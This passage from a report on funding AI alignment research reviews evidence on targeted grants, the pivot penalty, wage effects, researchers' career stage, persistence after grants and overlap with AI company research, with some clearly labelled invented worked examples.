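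Those averages include the applicants who lost. To isolate the effect of winning, Myers compared applications at different distances from the funding line. He estimated that a targeted grant raised the average impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) of the journals in which the winner published by about 16 percent, and an open grant by about 8 percent. After adjusting for the applicants' histories, the figures were 9 percent and 8 percent. With every adjustment, both were about 7 percent. None of these gaps between the two kinds of grant was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but the pattern fits Myers's view that targeted calls did well because of who applied. He concluded that more productive applicants may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research.

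If a targeted grant costs 10 percent more than an open one but leads to 20 percent more additional papers, each additional paper costs about 8 percent less.

A grant can create new work without moving scientists to a new topic, because a group that already studies the topic can hire another person or run more experiments. If alignment resembles medicine, a call's additional research may come much more from existing alignment groups growing than from outsiders changing field. However, those groups may well have other funding that could replace the grant.

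### Applying may matter more than winning

Myers's figure is the price of getting a scientist to apply. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, asked whether scientists' published research then moved toward the call's topic. They studied 21 targeted calls in science, engineering and medicine from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research between 2011 and 2018. The calls drew 1,234 applications from 931 people, and 152 of the applications were funded.

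Mancuso and Broström collected publications by the applicants and by researchers in Sweden who worked in the same subjects but had not applied. Software sorted the language of titles and abstracts into 200 topics and scored how closely each researcher's papers matched the text of the call, from five years before the call to five years after. Mancuso and Broström matched applicants with similar non-applicants, partly on their scores in each of the five years before the call, and then used difference-in-differences.

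| Comparison | Extra movement toward the call's topic (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All applicants and non-applicants | 0.123 |
| Rejected applicants and non-applicants | 0.116 |
| Winners and rejected applicants | −0.016 (not statistically significant) |

Applicants shifted their research toward the call's topic, but the winners shifted no further than the losers. Mancuso and Broström had expected the winners to shift further. They suggest that applicants keep the ideas and contacts they gain from writing a proposal even if it is rejected, and that some losers carry on with other money or a reduced version of the plan.

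Another explanation, less favorable to the funder, is that the applicants had already planned to move, so winners and losers would have moved in the same direction. Some of the apparent movement could also be new wording in titles and abstracts. An average difference near zero among 152 winning applications doesn't rule out a large effect on some of them.

The movement was small on any of these readings, about an eighth of a standard deviation. It can't be compared directly with Myers's price because the two studies measure similarity differently. If alignment calls work like the Swedish ones, applicants will shift a modest amount of effort toward alignment whether funded or not, and the grants themselves will add little to that shift. Regression discontinuity would miss the shift because it compares applicants only with one another.

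### The pivot penalty

Researchers who do move may produce work with less impact. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill et al., 2025, Nature) measured how far millions of papers and patents departed from their authors' earlier work. For papers, it compared the mix of journals a new paper cites with the mix in the same author's previous papers, giving a score from 0 if the two mixes are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work tended to have. This pivot penalty appeared across most fields and had grown over several decades. It also appeared among scientists who turned to COVID-19, when the need for outsiders' help was obvious and the topic attracted enormous attention.

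The COVID-19 result weakens one objection, that researchers mainly change topic when their old work is going badly. The pandemic gave scientists an outside reason to move, though they still chose whether to move and how far.

The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), which reviewed an earlier version of the study, praised the data and the breadth of the method but criticized the study for not exploring the benefits of pivoting enough. It also listed the timing of rewards and changing preferences among journals as alternative explanations, and questioned the use of journals in place of fields. Timing matters to a funder because, if outsiders' work takes longer to be recognized, an early citation count will make a move look worse than it was.

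The journals a researcher cites are also a poor measure of how far they have moved when the new topic is alignment. A robustness researcher who moves into alignment may keep citing papers from the same machine-learning conferences, and so would get a pivot score near zero. An economist who starts writing about the control of AI would get a high score, even if the mathematics stayed much the same.

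If a similar penalty applies to alignment, researchers who move into the field will produce less per hour than experienced ones, at least at first. The invented call in the worked example added 24 person-years to alignment, 18 of them from people who would otherwise have worked in other fields. If those 18 were only half as productive, the call would have added the equivalent of 15 experienced person-years, at about $667,000 each instead of $417,000. The true penalty could be smaller, because citations measure usefulness imperfectly. A funder that recruits economists wants them to bring ideas that alignment researchers lack, and one such idea could make up for many papers that are rarely cited.

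The penalty also gives cautious researchers a reason to stay near their current topics. If they expect a big move to hurt their record, they can propose the smallest change that will satisfy the reviewers.

### When more money mostly raises pay

Trying to move many scientists at once, rather than just one, can drive up the price for all of them. Austan Goolsbee made this argument in 1998, in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists responds slowly to pay, so when the US government spends more on research, part of the increase goes to paying the same people more. Goolsbee found that federal spending had raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in defense-related specialties such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of how well research funding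 works might be 30 to 50 percent too high.

The size of the problem depends on how readily people enter the field. Suppose that all of a field's money goes on pay, and that a 1 percent rise in pay attracts ε percent more researchers. If funding grows by a factor of g, the number of researchers grows by a factor of g^(ε/(1+ε)) and their pay by a factor of g^(1/(1+ε)). For a doubling of funding:

| Response of researchers to pay (ε) | Increase in researchers | Increase in pay |
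|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% |
| 10 | 88% | 7% |

A funder who measured the field by its spending would report the same growth in every row.

Higher pay can keep people from leaving and persuade students to train in the subject, so ε is larger over ten years than over one. But Goolsbee also pointed out that government money makes scientists more expensive for companies that receive none of it, which can reduce the research those companies do. Similarly, a newly funded alignment group could displace work at another safety group by hiring its staff.

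When the NIH's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, laboratories took on more people, mostly in junior positions. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a rapid rise in the number of postdoctoral researchers, especially those born overseas. The increase thus brought new people into American research rather than only redirecting existing effort. When budget growth slowed, much of the burden of adjusting fell on these newcomers, many of whom were competing for jobs that might be scarcer than when they had entered the field. A one-off alignment call that pays for doctoral students could have both effects on a smaller scale.

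### What carries over to alignment

Some of the reasons it takes so much money to move medical researchers to a new topic are weaker in machine learning. Myers writes that a piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000. A machine-learning researcher who turns to alignment can usually keep the same programming tools, train or test the same kinds of model, and publish at the same conferences. Economists and mathematicians also need little equipment, though they have more to learn and may get less credit for alignment papers in their own disciplines. Myers also lists habits of thought, personal taste and the influence of colleagues as obstacles to moving, and these remain even when the software is familiar.

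When researchers can easily move to a new topic, they can usually also easily relabel their existing work. A machine-learning researcher may need only a few weeks to start a real alignment project, but can describe an existing project as alignment in an afternoon. A funding call could therefore draw many applications from machine learning whether it redirected a lot of effort or very little.

Company salaries and computing power could raise the price of moving researchers to alignment. An NIH scientist who ignores a targeted call can apply for an open grant of similar size. A machine-learning researcher who ignores an alignment call may have a company offer with much higher pay and more computing power than any university can supply. Suppose the company would pay $400,000 a year and the grant allows a salary of $150,000. The funder must then cover the $250,000 gap or look for people who will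 accept less, however easy it is to learn about alignment.

Someone who already wants to work on alignment may need almost no money to switch to it. Some MATS alumni, for example, said they would have taken part without a stipend. The people who need the least money to move are also the most likely to have moved without the funding call.

The supply of good projects may be a tighter limit than the price. Before Open Philanthropy issued its 2025 call, Peter Favaloro, who worked on its technical AI safety grants, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had been limiting its giving. But he added that when staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they had been "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants they found. Few researchers may have been able and willing to do this work at the time. It could equally be that capable people had no reason to prepare proposals until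 someone advertised money for them, in which case the search would have missed projects that a call would have prompted.

Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants in 2025 were 3.4 times their 2024 total, so it did find many more projects it was willing to fund. This doesn't settle the question, because the cost of a person-year may also have risen. If it rose by 30 percent, the money bought only about 2.6 times as much research time, before subtracting work that other funders would have paid for. An evaluator should be able to check this by using the budgets in grant applications to divide the growth in spending into more people, higher pay and more computing power. Computing power should be counted separately because more of it can increase research even when the number of researchers is fixed.

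The same files could help estimate a switching cost for alignment, but one call isn't enough. Myers could measure the effect of money because the NIH had issued many calls with different amounts of funding. Everyone who considered the Alignment Project faced the same total fund, so an evaluator can't tell how many more economists would have applied for twice the money. A funder planning several calls could vary the total fund or the typical grant at random between disciplines, then compare how far the applicants' past work was from alignment in each. If the extra money mainly drew more people who already wrote about AI, it would have done little to redirect effort.

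The Alignment Project's awards came to roughly £34,000 in expected funding per application. In Myers's data, it took a fourfold increase to move scientists from one monkey vaccine to another. Quadrupling the Alignment Project's figure by funding more projects of the same size would mean about 240 grants and £108 million, or more if the larger fund attracted extra applicants. Few funders could afford to move researchers much further with money alone, so it is important to know which researchers will move for less.

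## Which researchers change most when they get a grant

Suppose a call adds an average of 3 months of alignment research per grantee. Every grantee might have done 3 extra months, or a quarter of them might have done 12 while the rest did what they would have done anyway. In the second case, a funder that could identify that quarter in advance and fund only them would get four times as much additional research per grant.

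How much a grant changes someone's work depends on how much more they can do with money than without it, and on whether they could have found the money elsewhere:

effect of a grant = (1 − chance of other funding) × (research with funding − research without any).

Suppose a researcher would do 24 months of alignment research with funding and 4 months without it. A grant adds 18 months on average if they had a 10 percent chance of finding other money, but only 2 months if they had a 90 percent chance.

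The evidence is mixed on whether grants matter most early in a career. We might expect them to, since Oliveira (2026) reports in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers demographic groups* that graduate students, postdoctoral fellows and assistant professors are especially vulnerable to cuts because they typically put their energy into a single grant.

### Evidence that junior researchers gain more

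In *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (2011), Jacob and Lefgren estimated that an NIH postdoctoral fellowship raised publications over the next five years by about 20 percent, compared with 7 percent for a standard NIH research grant. Both gains were about one paper, but the percentages differ because postdocs publish less. A fellowship mostly pays one person's stipend, so the extra paper cost far less than the $1.7 million of a typical standard grant.

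Arora and Gambardella (1996), in *The Impact Of NSF Support For Basic Research In Economics*, examined 1,473 applications to the NSF from 1985 to 1990, of which 414 succeeded. They scored each economist's publications in the five years before and after the application, giving more points to papers in influential journals and dividing each paper's points among its co-authors. A solo paper in the *American Economic Review* earned about 34 points, and one in a journal outside the top 50 earned 1.

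| Years since PhD | Winners' average score afterward | Estimated loss without the grant | Loss as a share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 122 | 46 | 38% |
| 6–10 | 108 | 31 | 29% |
| 11–15 | 84 | 19 | 22% |
| 16 or more | 94 | 5.5 | 6% |

Grant size also mattered most for the youngest winners. An extra $10,000 was associated with about 13 more points for them, about 2 for the most senior group, and almost none for those in between.

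These estimates depend heavily on how well the statistical model adjusted for researchers' ability. The winners had scored about twice as high as the losers before they applied (109 against 51), and their lead shrank slightly afterward. Arora and Gambardella also tried a simpler comparison, sorting male applicants into 32 groups by career stage, reviewers' score, institution and past publications. The winners' publications grew more than the losers' in 20 of the groups, but the difference was statistically significant at the 10 percent level in only four. In one other group, the losers did significantly better. Chance alone would produce about three significant results in 32 such comparisons, so this comparison only weakly supports the estimates.

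Ability is hardest to control for among junior researchers because they have published so little. Part of the 38 percent may therefore reflect reviewers' skill at spotting talent. Arora and Gambardella also suggested that only the "stars" may apply to the NSF early in their careers.

### Evidence against, and what could explain the clash

In Norway, Adda and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They estimated that a grant added 3.5 articles for researchers less than ten years past their first publication and 6.0 for everyone else, a statistically significant difference. However, they reported this split only before adjusting for application year, and that adjustment sharply reduced their overall estimate.

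The Russian study of young medical researchers, *The Impact of Funding through the RF President’s Grants for Young Scientists*, found no extra growth in articles or citations, or in the number of winners who defended a doctoral dissertation. Combining its results with studies of medical grants from four other countries showed a small positive effect, but this seemed to come from promising young scientists maturing, which would have happened without the grants.

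Some of the disagreement may come from how the studies measured research. In their Norwegian data, Adda and colleagues gave every co-author full credit for an article, while Arora and Gambardella divided the credit in their American data. A senior scientist who uses a grant to hire two postdocs may be a co-author on all the postdocs' papers. For each paper with five authors, the scientist would get credit for a whole article in the Norwegian study, but a fifth of the journal's points in the American one. Full credit therefore makes grants to leaders of large groups look more productive.

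Measuring a grant's effect in extra articles also makes it look larger for people who publish a lot. If junior Norwegian researchers without grants published less than 58 percent as many articles as their seniors, the juniors' 3.5 extra articles would be the larger percentage gain. Adda and colleagues did not report separate averages for the two age groups, so we can't tell whether this was the case.

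The two studies also used different cutoffs between junior and senior researchers. An economist seven years past a PhD is outside the group that gained most in the American study, but could still count as young in the Norwegian one.

Timing could matter too. Adda and colleagues counted articles from the second to the fourth year after an application. They suspected that younger researchers' grants more often paid for training, which may reduce output for a while before increasing it.

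The studies also cover different fields. In Norway, the estimated gain was 8.5 articles in medicine but a statistically insignificant 1.2 in social science. An age pattern among American economists might therefore not appear in a sample that includes doctors and engineers.

Seniority may also be a better sign of access to other funding in some countries than in others. A well-known American economist turned down by the NSF may have several other places to apply, while a well-known Norwegian scientist has fewer because one council is the main funder of every discipline. If access to other money is what matters, both results could be right, and an alignment funder should ask about applicants' other options instead of guessing from their age.

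### The next grant down the ranking

A funder could try to reach people with fewer options by passing over some top-ranked applicants and funding the next ones down. How much this lowers the quality of the funded proposals depends on how quickly quality falls with rank.

The NIH's scores contain some information about quality. Li and Agha studied more than 130,000 NIH grants and found that a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer publications, after controlling for the investigator's record. But *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* describes a study of 6,873 heart, lung and blood grants in which rankings barely predicted major successes. If one grant led to a paper in the top tenth and another didn't, the successful grant would have ranked higher only 52 percent of the time. Both studies covered only funded proposals.

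The NIH's heart, lung and blood institute (NHLBI) used the 2009 stimulus to fund 165 grants below its usual line, which was about the best 15 percent of applications. It planned to use the new money for good proposals down to the 25th percentile if they could make significant advances in two years, and for those from early-stage investigators down to the 35th. The extra grants were smaller and shorter than the regular ones.

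Their citation impact per dollar was not clearly different, but the difference could still be sizable. Suppose the extra grants had an estimated 5 percent less impact per dollar, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 30 percent less to 20 percent more. A researcher would report no clear difference, even though the impact could be 30 percent lower. To show that the groups are practically equal, a researcher must first decide the largest difference that would be unimportant, then show that the confidence interval includes no difference larger than that.

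The institute also didn't choose the extra grants at random. Projects that can make progress in two years may produce papers sooner than typical projects just below the funding line. Small grants can also look productive per dollar if a laboratory's first dollars achieve more than its later ones.

Other evidence suggests that quality did fall. Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, compared regular grants with stimulus grants across the agency. The NIH used the stimulus to fund 3,869 projects in 2009 and 628 in 2010 that it had previously passed over. Publications from the stimulus projects had 13.8 percent less citation impact per dollar than those from regular projects. They were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to be among the 5 percent most cited, although the stimulus projects were no more likely to produce nothing.

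The gap almost disappeared when Park and colleagues adjusted for features such as team size, recent grant money and the institution's past awards. The adjustment helps explain the gap, but the full 13.8 percent is the relevant figure for a funder deciding how far down its ranked list to fund, because it can't separate the applicants from these features.

Park and colleagues also found that the stimulus grants were more likely than regular ones to go to teams with past NIH grants. Funding lower-ranked applications therefore didn't shift grants toward newcomers, and many of the extra winners may have been able to find other money.

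### What the runners-up paper tested

In September 2026, *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* asked how a funder that can support a few more proposals should choose among those it has rejected. A golden ticket lets one reviewer save a proposal that the rest of the panel would turn down. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given golden tickets to reviewers in one program since 2017, and the NSF has proposed trials of them.

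The paper uses data from a leading AI conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, rather than from a funder. The conference publishes reviewers' scores for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. The analysis used 10,625 rejected papers from 2017 to 2024, though it could find later citations for only about 70 percent of them. It ranked each year's rejected papers by several rules and selected the top papers from each list, a tenth as many as the conference had accepted that year. It compared their citations over two years with those expected from a random draw among all the rejected papers. The gains are in percentile points, where 100 is the most cited paper submitted that year.

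| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Gain over a random draw | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | 5.6 | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement among reviewers | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Choosing papers by average score did about 7.75 points better than choosing those with a single enthusiastic reviewer. Its advantage over a random draw was larger, at 10.7 points, when the rule selected a hundredth as many papers as the conference accepted. So the rejected papers with the highest average scores were clearly better cited than the rest, and the advantage shrank further down the list.

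These results support funding the proposal with the next-highest average score when a funder has a little more money. They don't count against partial lotteries, which leave out the weakest proposals. They also don't test real golden tickets, since reviewers may know things about a proposal that their scores don't show. A single enthusiastic reviewer might also be better at finding rare breakthroughs, which average citations would miss.

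*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* also can't show what a grant would have changed. It studies papers that were already finished when the conference rejected them, and nobody gave their authors money afterward. A rule that selects highly cited papers could select the researchers who least need help.

### Choosing among alignment applicants

None of these studies measured alignment research. They suggest how to compare applicants, but an alignment funder has to supply its own numbers. Here are invented numbers for four applicants asking for the same amount of money over two years.

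| Applicant | Months of alignment research with funding | Months without any | Chance of other funding | Months the grant adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded professor | 24 | 12 | 80% | 2.4 |
| Junior academic | 24 | 8 | 40% | 9.6 |
| Independent researcher | 24 | 6 | 50% | 9.0 |
| Researcher from another field | 18 | 0 | 10% | 16.2 |

Reviewers would probably rank the professor first, but the grant adds little because other funders would probably agree and support the professor anyway. For the two grants to add equal value, the professor's research would have to be four times as valuable per month as the junior academic's. That is possible, because a few researchers may be far more productive than everyone else, but a funder that looks only at quality won't make the comparison. A funder can also make the opposite mistake and support a weak project because nobody else would.

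A professor with plenty of money can still use a grant to create new work, for example by hiring a postdoc who would otherwise have stayed in physics. The postdoc's research changes completely, even if the professor's barely does. But if the professor moves an existing student from one grant to another, the call may have added nothing. A funder should therefore ask whom the money will pay and what that person would otherwise do.

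It seems reasonable to expect junior academics to change most, given the fellowship results, but the Russian and Norwegian studies are good reasons not to assume that they always gain more. How committed they already are to alignment matters too. Many MATS fellows, for example, expected to do alignment research even without the program.

The studies of career stage provide little evidence about independent researchers, who usually have no university salary. With a grant, some of them may work on alignment full-time instead of in the evenings after another job. Others are well known to several alignment funders and could replace the money quickly.

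Researchers from other fields often have a secure salary and would keep doing research without the grant, so the money mostly changes what they study. The hypothetical newcomer's 16.2 months is the highest figure in the table, but if unfamiliarity with alignment halves their productivity, the grant adds the equivalent of only 8.1 months of work by an experienced alignment researcher, which is less than the junior academic's figure.

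Reviewers may also disagree about newcomers' proposals. An economist's proposal could excite a panel's only economist but leave the alignment researchers unsure. The conference results suggest that funding such proposals won't produce more citations than choosing at random, but the work may be unusually likely to depend on the grant, because a project that only one reviewer wants is less likely to have another offer. An evaluator could compare any Alignment Project awards that only one coalition partner wanted with those that several wanted, and check how many in each group had applied for money elsewhere.

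## Whether the research continues after the grant ends

A grant may lead to extra months of research after it ends, as well as while it lasts. *Persistence* is the part of a grant's effect that continues after the money runs out. For example, when a two-year alignment grant ends, a mathematician might keep working on alignment for a decade or go straight back to number theory.

To judge whether research continues after a grant ends, an evaluator can check three things. The first is whether the grantee spends more time on alignment afterward than they would have without the grant. The second is whether students and postdocs hired on the grant go on to do alignment research they would not otherwise have done. The third is whether people outside the project, with no money from the call, build on its results. One of these effects can last without the others. For example, a professor may drop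 alignment the month the grant ends while a former postdoc makes a career of it.

### Why staying in the field proves little

A grantee who still works on alignment five years later may have planned to do so before receiving the grant. Similarly, MATS's figure that about 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety or security may include people who already planned to work in the field. A funder could get a figure close to 100 percent by giving all its grants to established safety groups.

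To separate a lasting move from an existing commitment, the evaluator needs a comparison group here too. These are invented alignment shares:

| | Three years before | During the grant | Three years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantees | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Similar researchers without the grant | 10% | 15% | 20% |

Only a fifth of the grant's effect persisted. The grantees kept half of their 30-point rise, but the other researchers were also moving into alignment. Subtracting the other researchers' rise gives an effect of (40 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 25 points during the grant and (25 − 10) − (20 − 10) = 5 points afterward.

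Even if only a fifth of the increase outlasts the grant, it could matter. Over a three-year grant, an increase of 25 percentage points adds 0.75 person-years of alignment research per grantee. If 5 of those points lasted for ten years after the grant, they would add another 0.5 person-years.

The effect can also shrink without anyone leaving alignment. Suppose the grantees had stayed at 40 percent while the comparison group rose to 35 percent. The later effect would again be 5 points, but this time because the comparison group had caught up, which would mean the grant sped up a move that was coming anyway. An evaluator should therefore publish both groups' figures as well as the difference between them.

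Who pays for the later work also matters. If a grantee continues on a second alignment grant, we don't yet know whether they would keep doing alignment research without such funding. Continuing on an ordinary university salary is better evidence of a lasting move.

### Scientists often return to their old topics

The most direct evidence on research topics comes from Britain. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) studied 10,475 grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. They matched researchers whose funders had set the aims of their grants with similar researchers who had proposed their own. They used citation links to sort each person's papers into topics, and compared the mix before, during and after the grant. Researchers with funder-set aims changed topic more, but both groups tended to move back toward their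 original interests after the grant ended.

That is discouraging for a funder who hopes that one grant will recruit someone permanently. However, Madsen and Nielsen compared two kinds of grant, so their result doesn't show what the same people would have studied with no grant.

The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) in London has examined the same question with data from Norwegian and Swiss funders. *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, by Brady, Traag and colleagues, described the design in 2025, when the project also included a Danish foundation. The team had collected data on over 10,000 targeted grants and over 80,000 open ones, and used the open grants to estimate how much researchers' topics change without targeted funding. Initial results suggested that researchers' publications closely matched the topics the targeted programs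 funded. The match would also be close if the programs had mostly picked people already working on those topics.

RoRI's *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?* describes the finished study, which compared lead investigators' publications before, during and after their targeted grants. Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape* reported that the study concluded targeted calls don't change what scientists study in the longer term. The programs may have picked people who already worked on the funded topics, or researchers may have moved to those topics and then moved back.

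The Swedish calls look somewhat better. Mancuso and Broström found that applicants' extra movement toward the call's topic leveled off from about the third year and showed no sign of reversing by the fifth. But the grants ran for several years, so the fifth year after a call may be soon after the money ended. They also found weak evidence that junior winners moved away from the topic compared with junior losers. They suggest that the selection may have favored projects already under way, and that winners turned to something new some time after receiving the grant. They also report that Myers, in his NIH data, found that winners moved further toward the topic than losers, but that this effect had faded after five years.

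Researchers may be more likely to stay in alignment after a grant ends than they were in these fields. A British physicist whose funding program closed may have had no other funder to apply to for work on the same topic, whereas spending on alignment has been growing quickly. The growth in funding probably helps machine-learning researchers most, since alignment papers may earn economists and mathematicians less credit in their own disciplines.

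*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), a study of biomedical publications, supports giving targeted money to researchers who already work on the topic. A funder who did this would see a high share of grantees continue working on the topic after their grants ended, but most of them would have done so anyway.

### Later money and careers

A grant can also have a lasting effect by helping its winner get the next one. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch program that gives recent PhDs €250,000 each. The program funds strictly by score, which suits regression discontinuity well. They compared the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers:

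| | Just below the funding line | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over the next eight years, applicants who narrowly won a grant collected about €180,000 more in funding than those who narrowly missed, not counting the original grant. But Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the funding cutoff. They suggest that winners received more funding because the earlier win impressed reviewers, or because the grant gave them time to write better proposals.

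About 25 percent of the near misses who applied for a mid-career grant won one (10 ÷ 40), compared with 44 percent of the narrow winners who applied (26 ÷ 59). Based on these rates, the near misses' lower application rate explains roughly a third to a half of the 16-point gap in winning. The near misses were no more likely than the narrow winners to have left academia or the country. In the United States, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that narrowly losing made junior scientists more likely to disappear from the NIH system altogether.

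European Research Council (ERC) grants show less of an advantage. The grants typically last five years, and earlier reports had followed winners for only two to five years, while they were still spending the money. Ghirelli and colleagues followed everyone who applied between 2007 and 2013 for up to nine years after the award. Near the cutoff, where the study had found no effect on research output, winners later got more money from other EU programs but not more grants in total, which suggests that the rejected applicants found funding elsewhere.

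Ghirelli and colleagues also used difference-in-differences to compare all winners with all losers. This time they found lasting gains in output and impact in several fields, including chemistry and medicine, apparently driven by the top-ranked applicants. The grants may have helped the best applicants most, or reviewers may have picked people who would soon have outperformed the others anyway. A check of earlier publication trends could miss the second possibility.

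These results don't show that anyone stayed with a topic, because both studies counted research and funding on any subject. If an alignment grant helps an economist win a large grant for work on auctions, the economist benefits greatly but may stop working on alignment.

### When a lab's money stops for a month

Students and postdocs are more exposed than professors when funding ends. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied what happens when a renewed NIH grant arrives late. They compared laboratories that waited more than 30 days for the renewed funding with those that did not, and followed the staff through university payroll, tax and census records.

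Their main sample was about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories with a single major NIH grant. After a gap in funding, these people became 3 percentage points more likely not to be working in the United States, an increase of almost 40 percent. The effect lasted at least five years, although every grant was eventually renewed. About half of the people behind the increase had left the country. Most of them also published less, so they don't seem to have just continued their research abroad.

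The increase was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdocs, but Tham and colleagues found no effect on faculty employment. They also found no effect in laboratories with several major grants, which could presumably move salaries between grants. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones.

An earlier study, *Science, Interrupted* (Tham 2020), found that single-grant laboratories cut spending suddenly when their funding was interrupted. At the lowest point, they spent 94 percent less than uninterrupted laboratories, and their spending caught up about nine months after the old grant expired. The estimates for publications were too imprecise to show whether output suffered. An evaluator who tracked only the lead scientist's papers could therefore conclude that the research had continued, even though some of the people trained on it had left permanently.

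These results are for temporary gaps in funding. A permanent end could be worse, because the money never comes back, or better, because everyone knows the date in advance and can plan around it. The 2015 alignment call made planning harder than necessary. Open Philanthropy noted that most of the call's multi-year grants were paid as a series of one-year grants, and that grantees would have found it easier to plan hires with a single longer grant.

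The same problem could soon affect the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute recommended projects of up to 24 months, so some postdocs will need other funding by early 2028. Those with machine-learning skills may move to an AI company or another safety group, where they could still work on alignment.

### When other people take up the work

To test whether a research line has spread, an evaluator can check whether people who have never published with the grantees use their method, dataset or theorem in studies that would not have been possible without it. This is a better test than counting citations, because many papers cite earlier work only in passing. For a small call, the evaluator could read the papers that cite each project's most important result and count those that meet both conditions.

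This count should also be compared with what would have happened without the grant. If another team published much the same idea a year later, the grant brought the research forward by about a year. Research can also spread without help from the call. For example, a second team wrote about Energy Conserving Descent with no alignment funding.

### A follow-up of the 2015 grantees

Open Philanthropy reviewed the 2015 call while many of its projects were still running, which was too early to show whether the research would continue after the grants ended. Enough time has now passed for a small team to check.

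The team would list the lead investigators of all 37 projects, along with the students and postdocs they paid, and sort their papers into three periods:

| Period | Publication years |
|---|---|
| Before the call | 2012–2014 |
| During the grant | 2016–2018 |
| After the grant | 2020–2022 |

The gaps are there because papers from 2015 could already reflect interest in the call, and many from 2019 would report research that the grants had paid for. Qian and colleagues found that the number of papers from a US federal grant typically peaks two to four years after it starts, then declines gradually. Some papers from 2020 or later will still come from the grant, so the team should mark any that acknowledge it and calculate the result with and without them. For shorter grants, the "after" period should start earlier.

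Coders who don't know which authors won grants would then judge whether each paper is about alignment, using one definition for all three periods.

The hardest choice is whom to compare the grantees with. Researchers who resembled them in field, seniority and 2012–2014 publications are easy to find, but may never have cared about AI safety. People who signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter on research priorities for beneficial AI had at least shown an interest in the subject. The roughly 260 rejected applicants would be a better comparison group, if the institute kept their names and would share them.

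Another possible comparison group is people who won similar grants later. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) compares researchers who have won their first NSF education grant with those who will win one in a later year, so both groups are the kind of people who get funded. In alignment, though, later winners may have been chosen because they had already moved into the field, which would make the 2015 grants look less effective than they were.

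The study would be small. Sixteen of the 37 projects concerned policy, belonged to effective altruism groups or went to the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer program, if no project falls into two of these categories. Papers are a poor measure of many of these, which leaves about 21 projects. With four comparison researchers for each lead investigator, and a standard deviation of 30 points in how much people's alignment share changes, the 95 percent margin of error is

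1.96 × 30 × √(1/21 + 1/84) ≈ 14 points.

The study would have nearly an 80 percent chance of detecting a lasting effect of 20 points, but would probably miss an effect of 5 points. It could still show what happened to each project, which would help funders plan the next call.

### Researchers who join AI companies

Some of the people in such a study will have moved to AI companies, where a researcher may continue the same work but stop publishing it. Judging by paper counts, a study would wrongly conclude that these researchers had left alignment. Counting every company researcher as still in the field would also be wrong, since many work on making models more capable.

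Suppose the study finds the following in 2020–2022. The numbers are invented.

| | Grantees | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing on alignment | 8 | 17 |
| Publishing only on other topics, or left research | 9 | 59 |
| At an AI company and not publishing | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 21 | 84 |

If none of the silent company researchers work on alignment, 38 percent of the grantees are still in the field, compared with 20 percent of the comparison group, a difference of 18 points. The difference rises to 37 points if all the silent grantees work on alignment and none of the silent researchers in the comparison group do. It falls to 8 points if all the silent researchers in the comparison group work on alignment and none of the silent grantees do.

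Tham and colleagues had a similar problem, because American tax records don't track anyone who moves abroad. They used publications to find out whether those people were still doing research. Here the evaluator has to find people who no longer publish papers, using job histories, company reports and the author lists of technical documents. Job titles will often be too vague to show whether someone was working on alignment. But only 12 people in this example are in doubt, so the evaluator could write to each of them and ask how much of their time in those years went to alignment.

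## Whether academic grants duplicate the safety research of AI companies

A project can be new to the researchers who won the grant and still add little, because an AI company was about to publish the same result. Evaluators can't detect this from career histories or comparisons with rejected applicants. They also have to work out what the companies would have done, and when.

In the worked example, the call's lasting addition to alignment was 24 person-years. If companies would soon have published a quarter of those results anyway, only 18 person-years went into results that the field would otherwise have lacked, and the cost per person-year rises from about $417,000 to about $556,000. This can understate the call's contribution, since a company that sees the academics' paper in time can move its own researchers to other work. If it saves 3 person-years that way and spends them on other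 alignment research, the total is 21. Duplication wastes the most work when both teams finish without knowing about each other.

### Duplication, replication and complementary work

Two projects are duplicates if they answer the same question in much the same way and nobody learns anything from the second answer. In independent replication, a separate team deliberately repeats a question to check whether the first result holds up. Complementary work answers a different question or supplies something the other team lacks, so the two results are more useful together.

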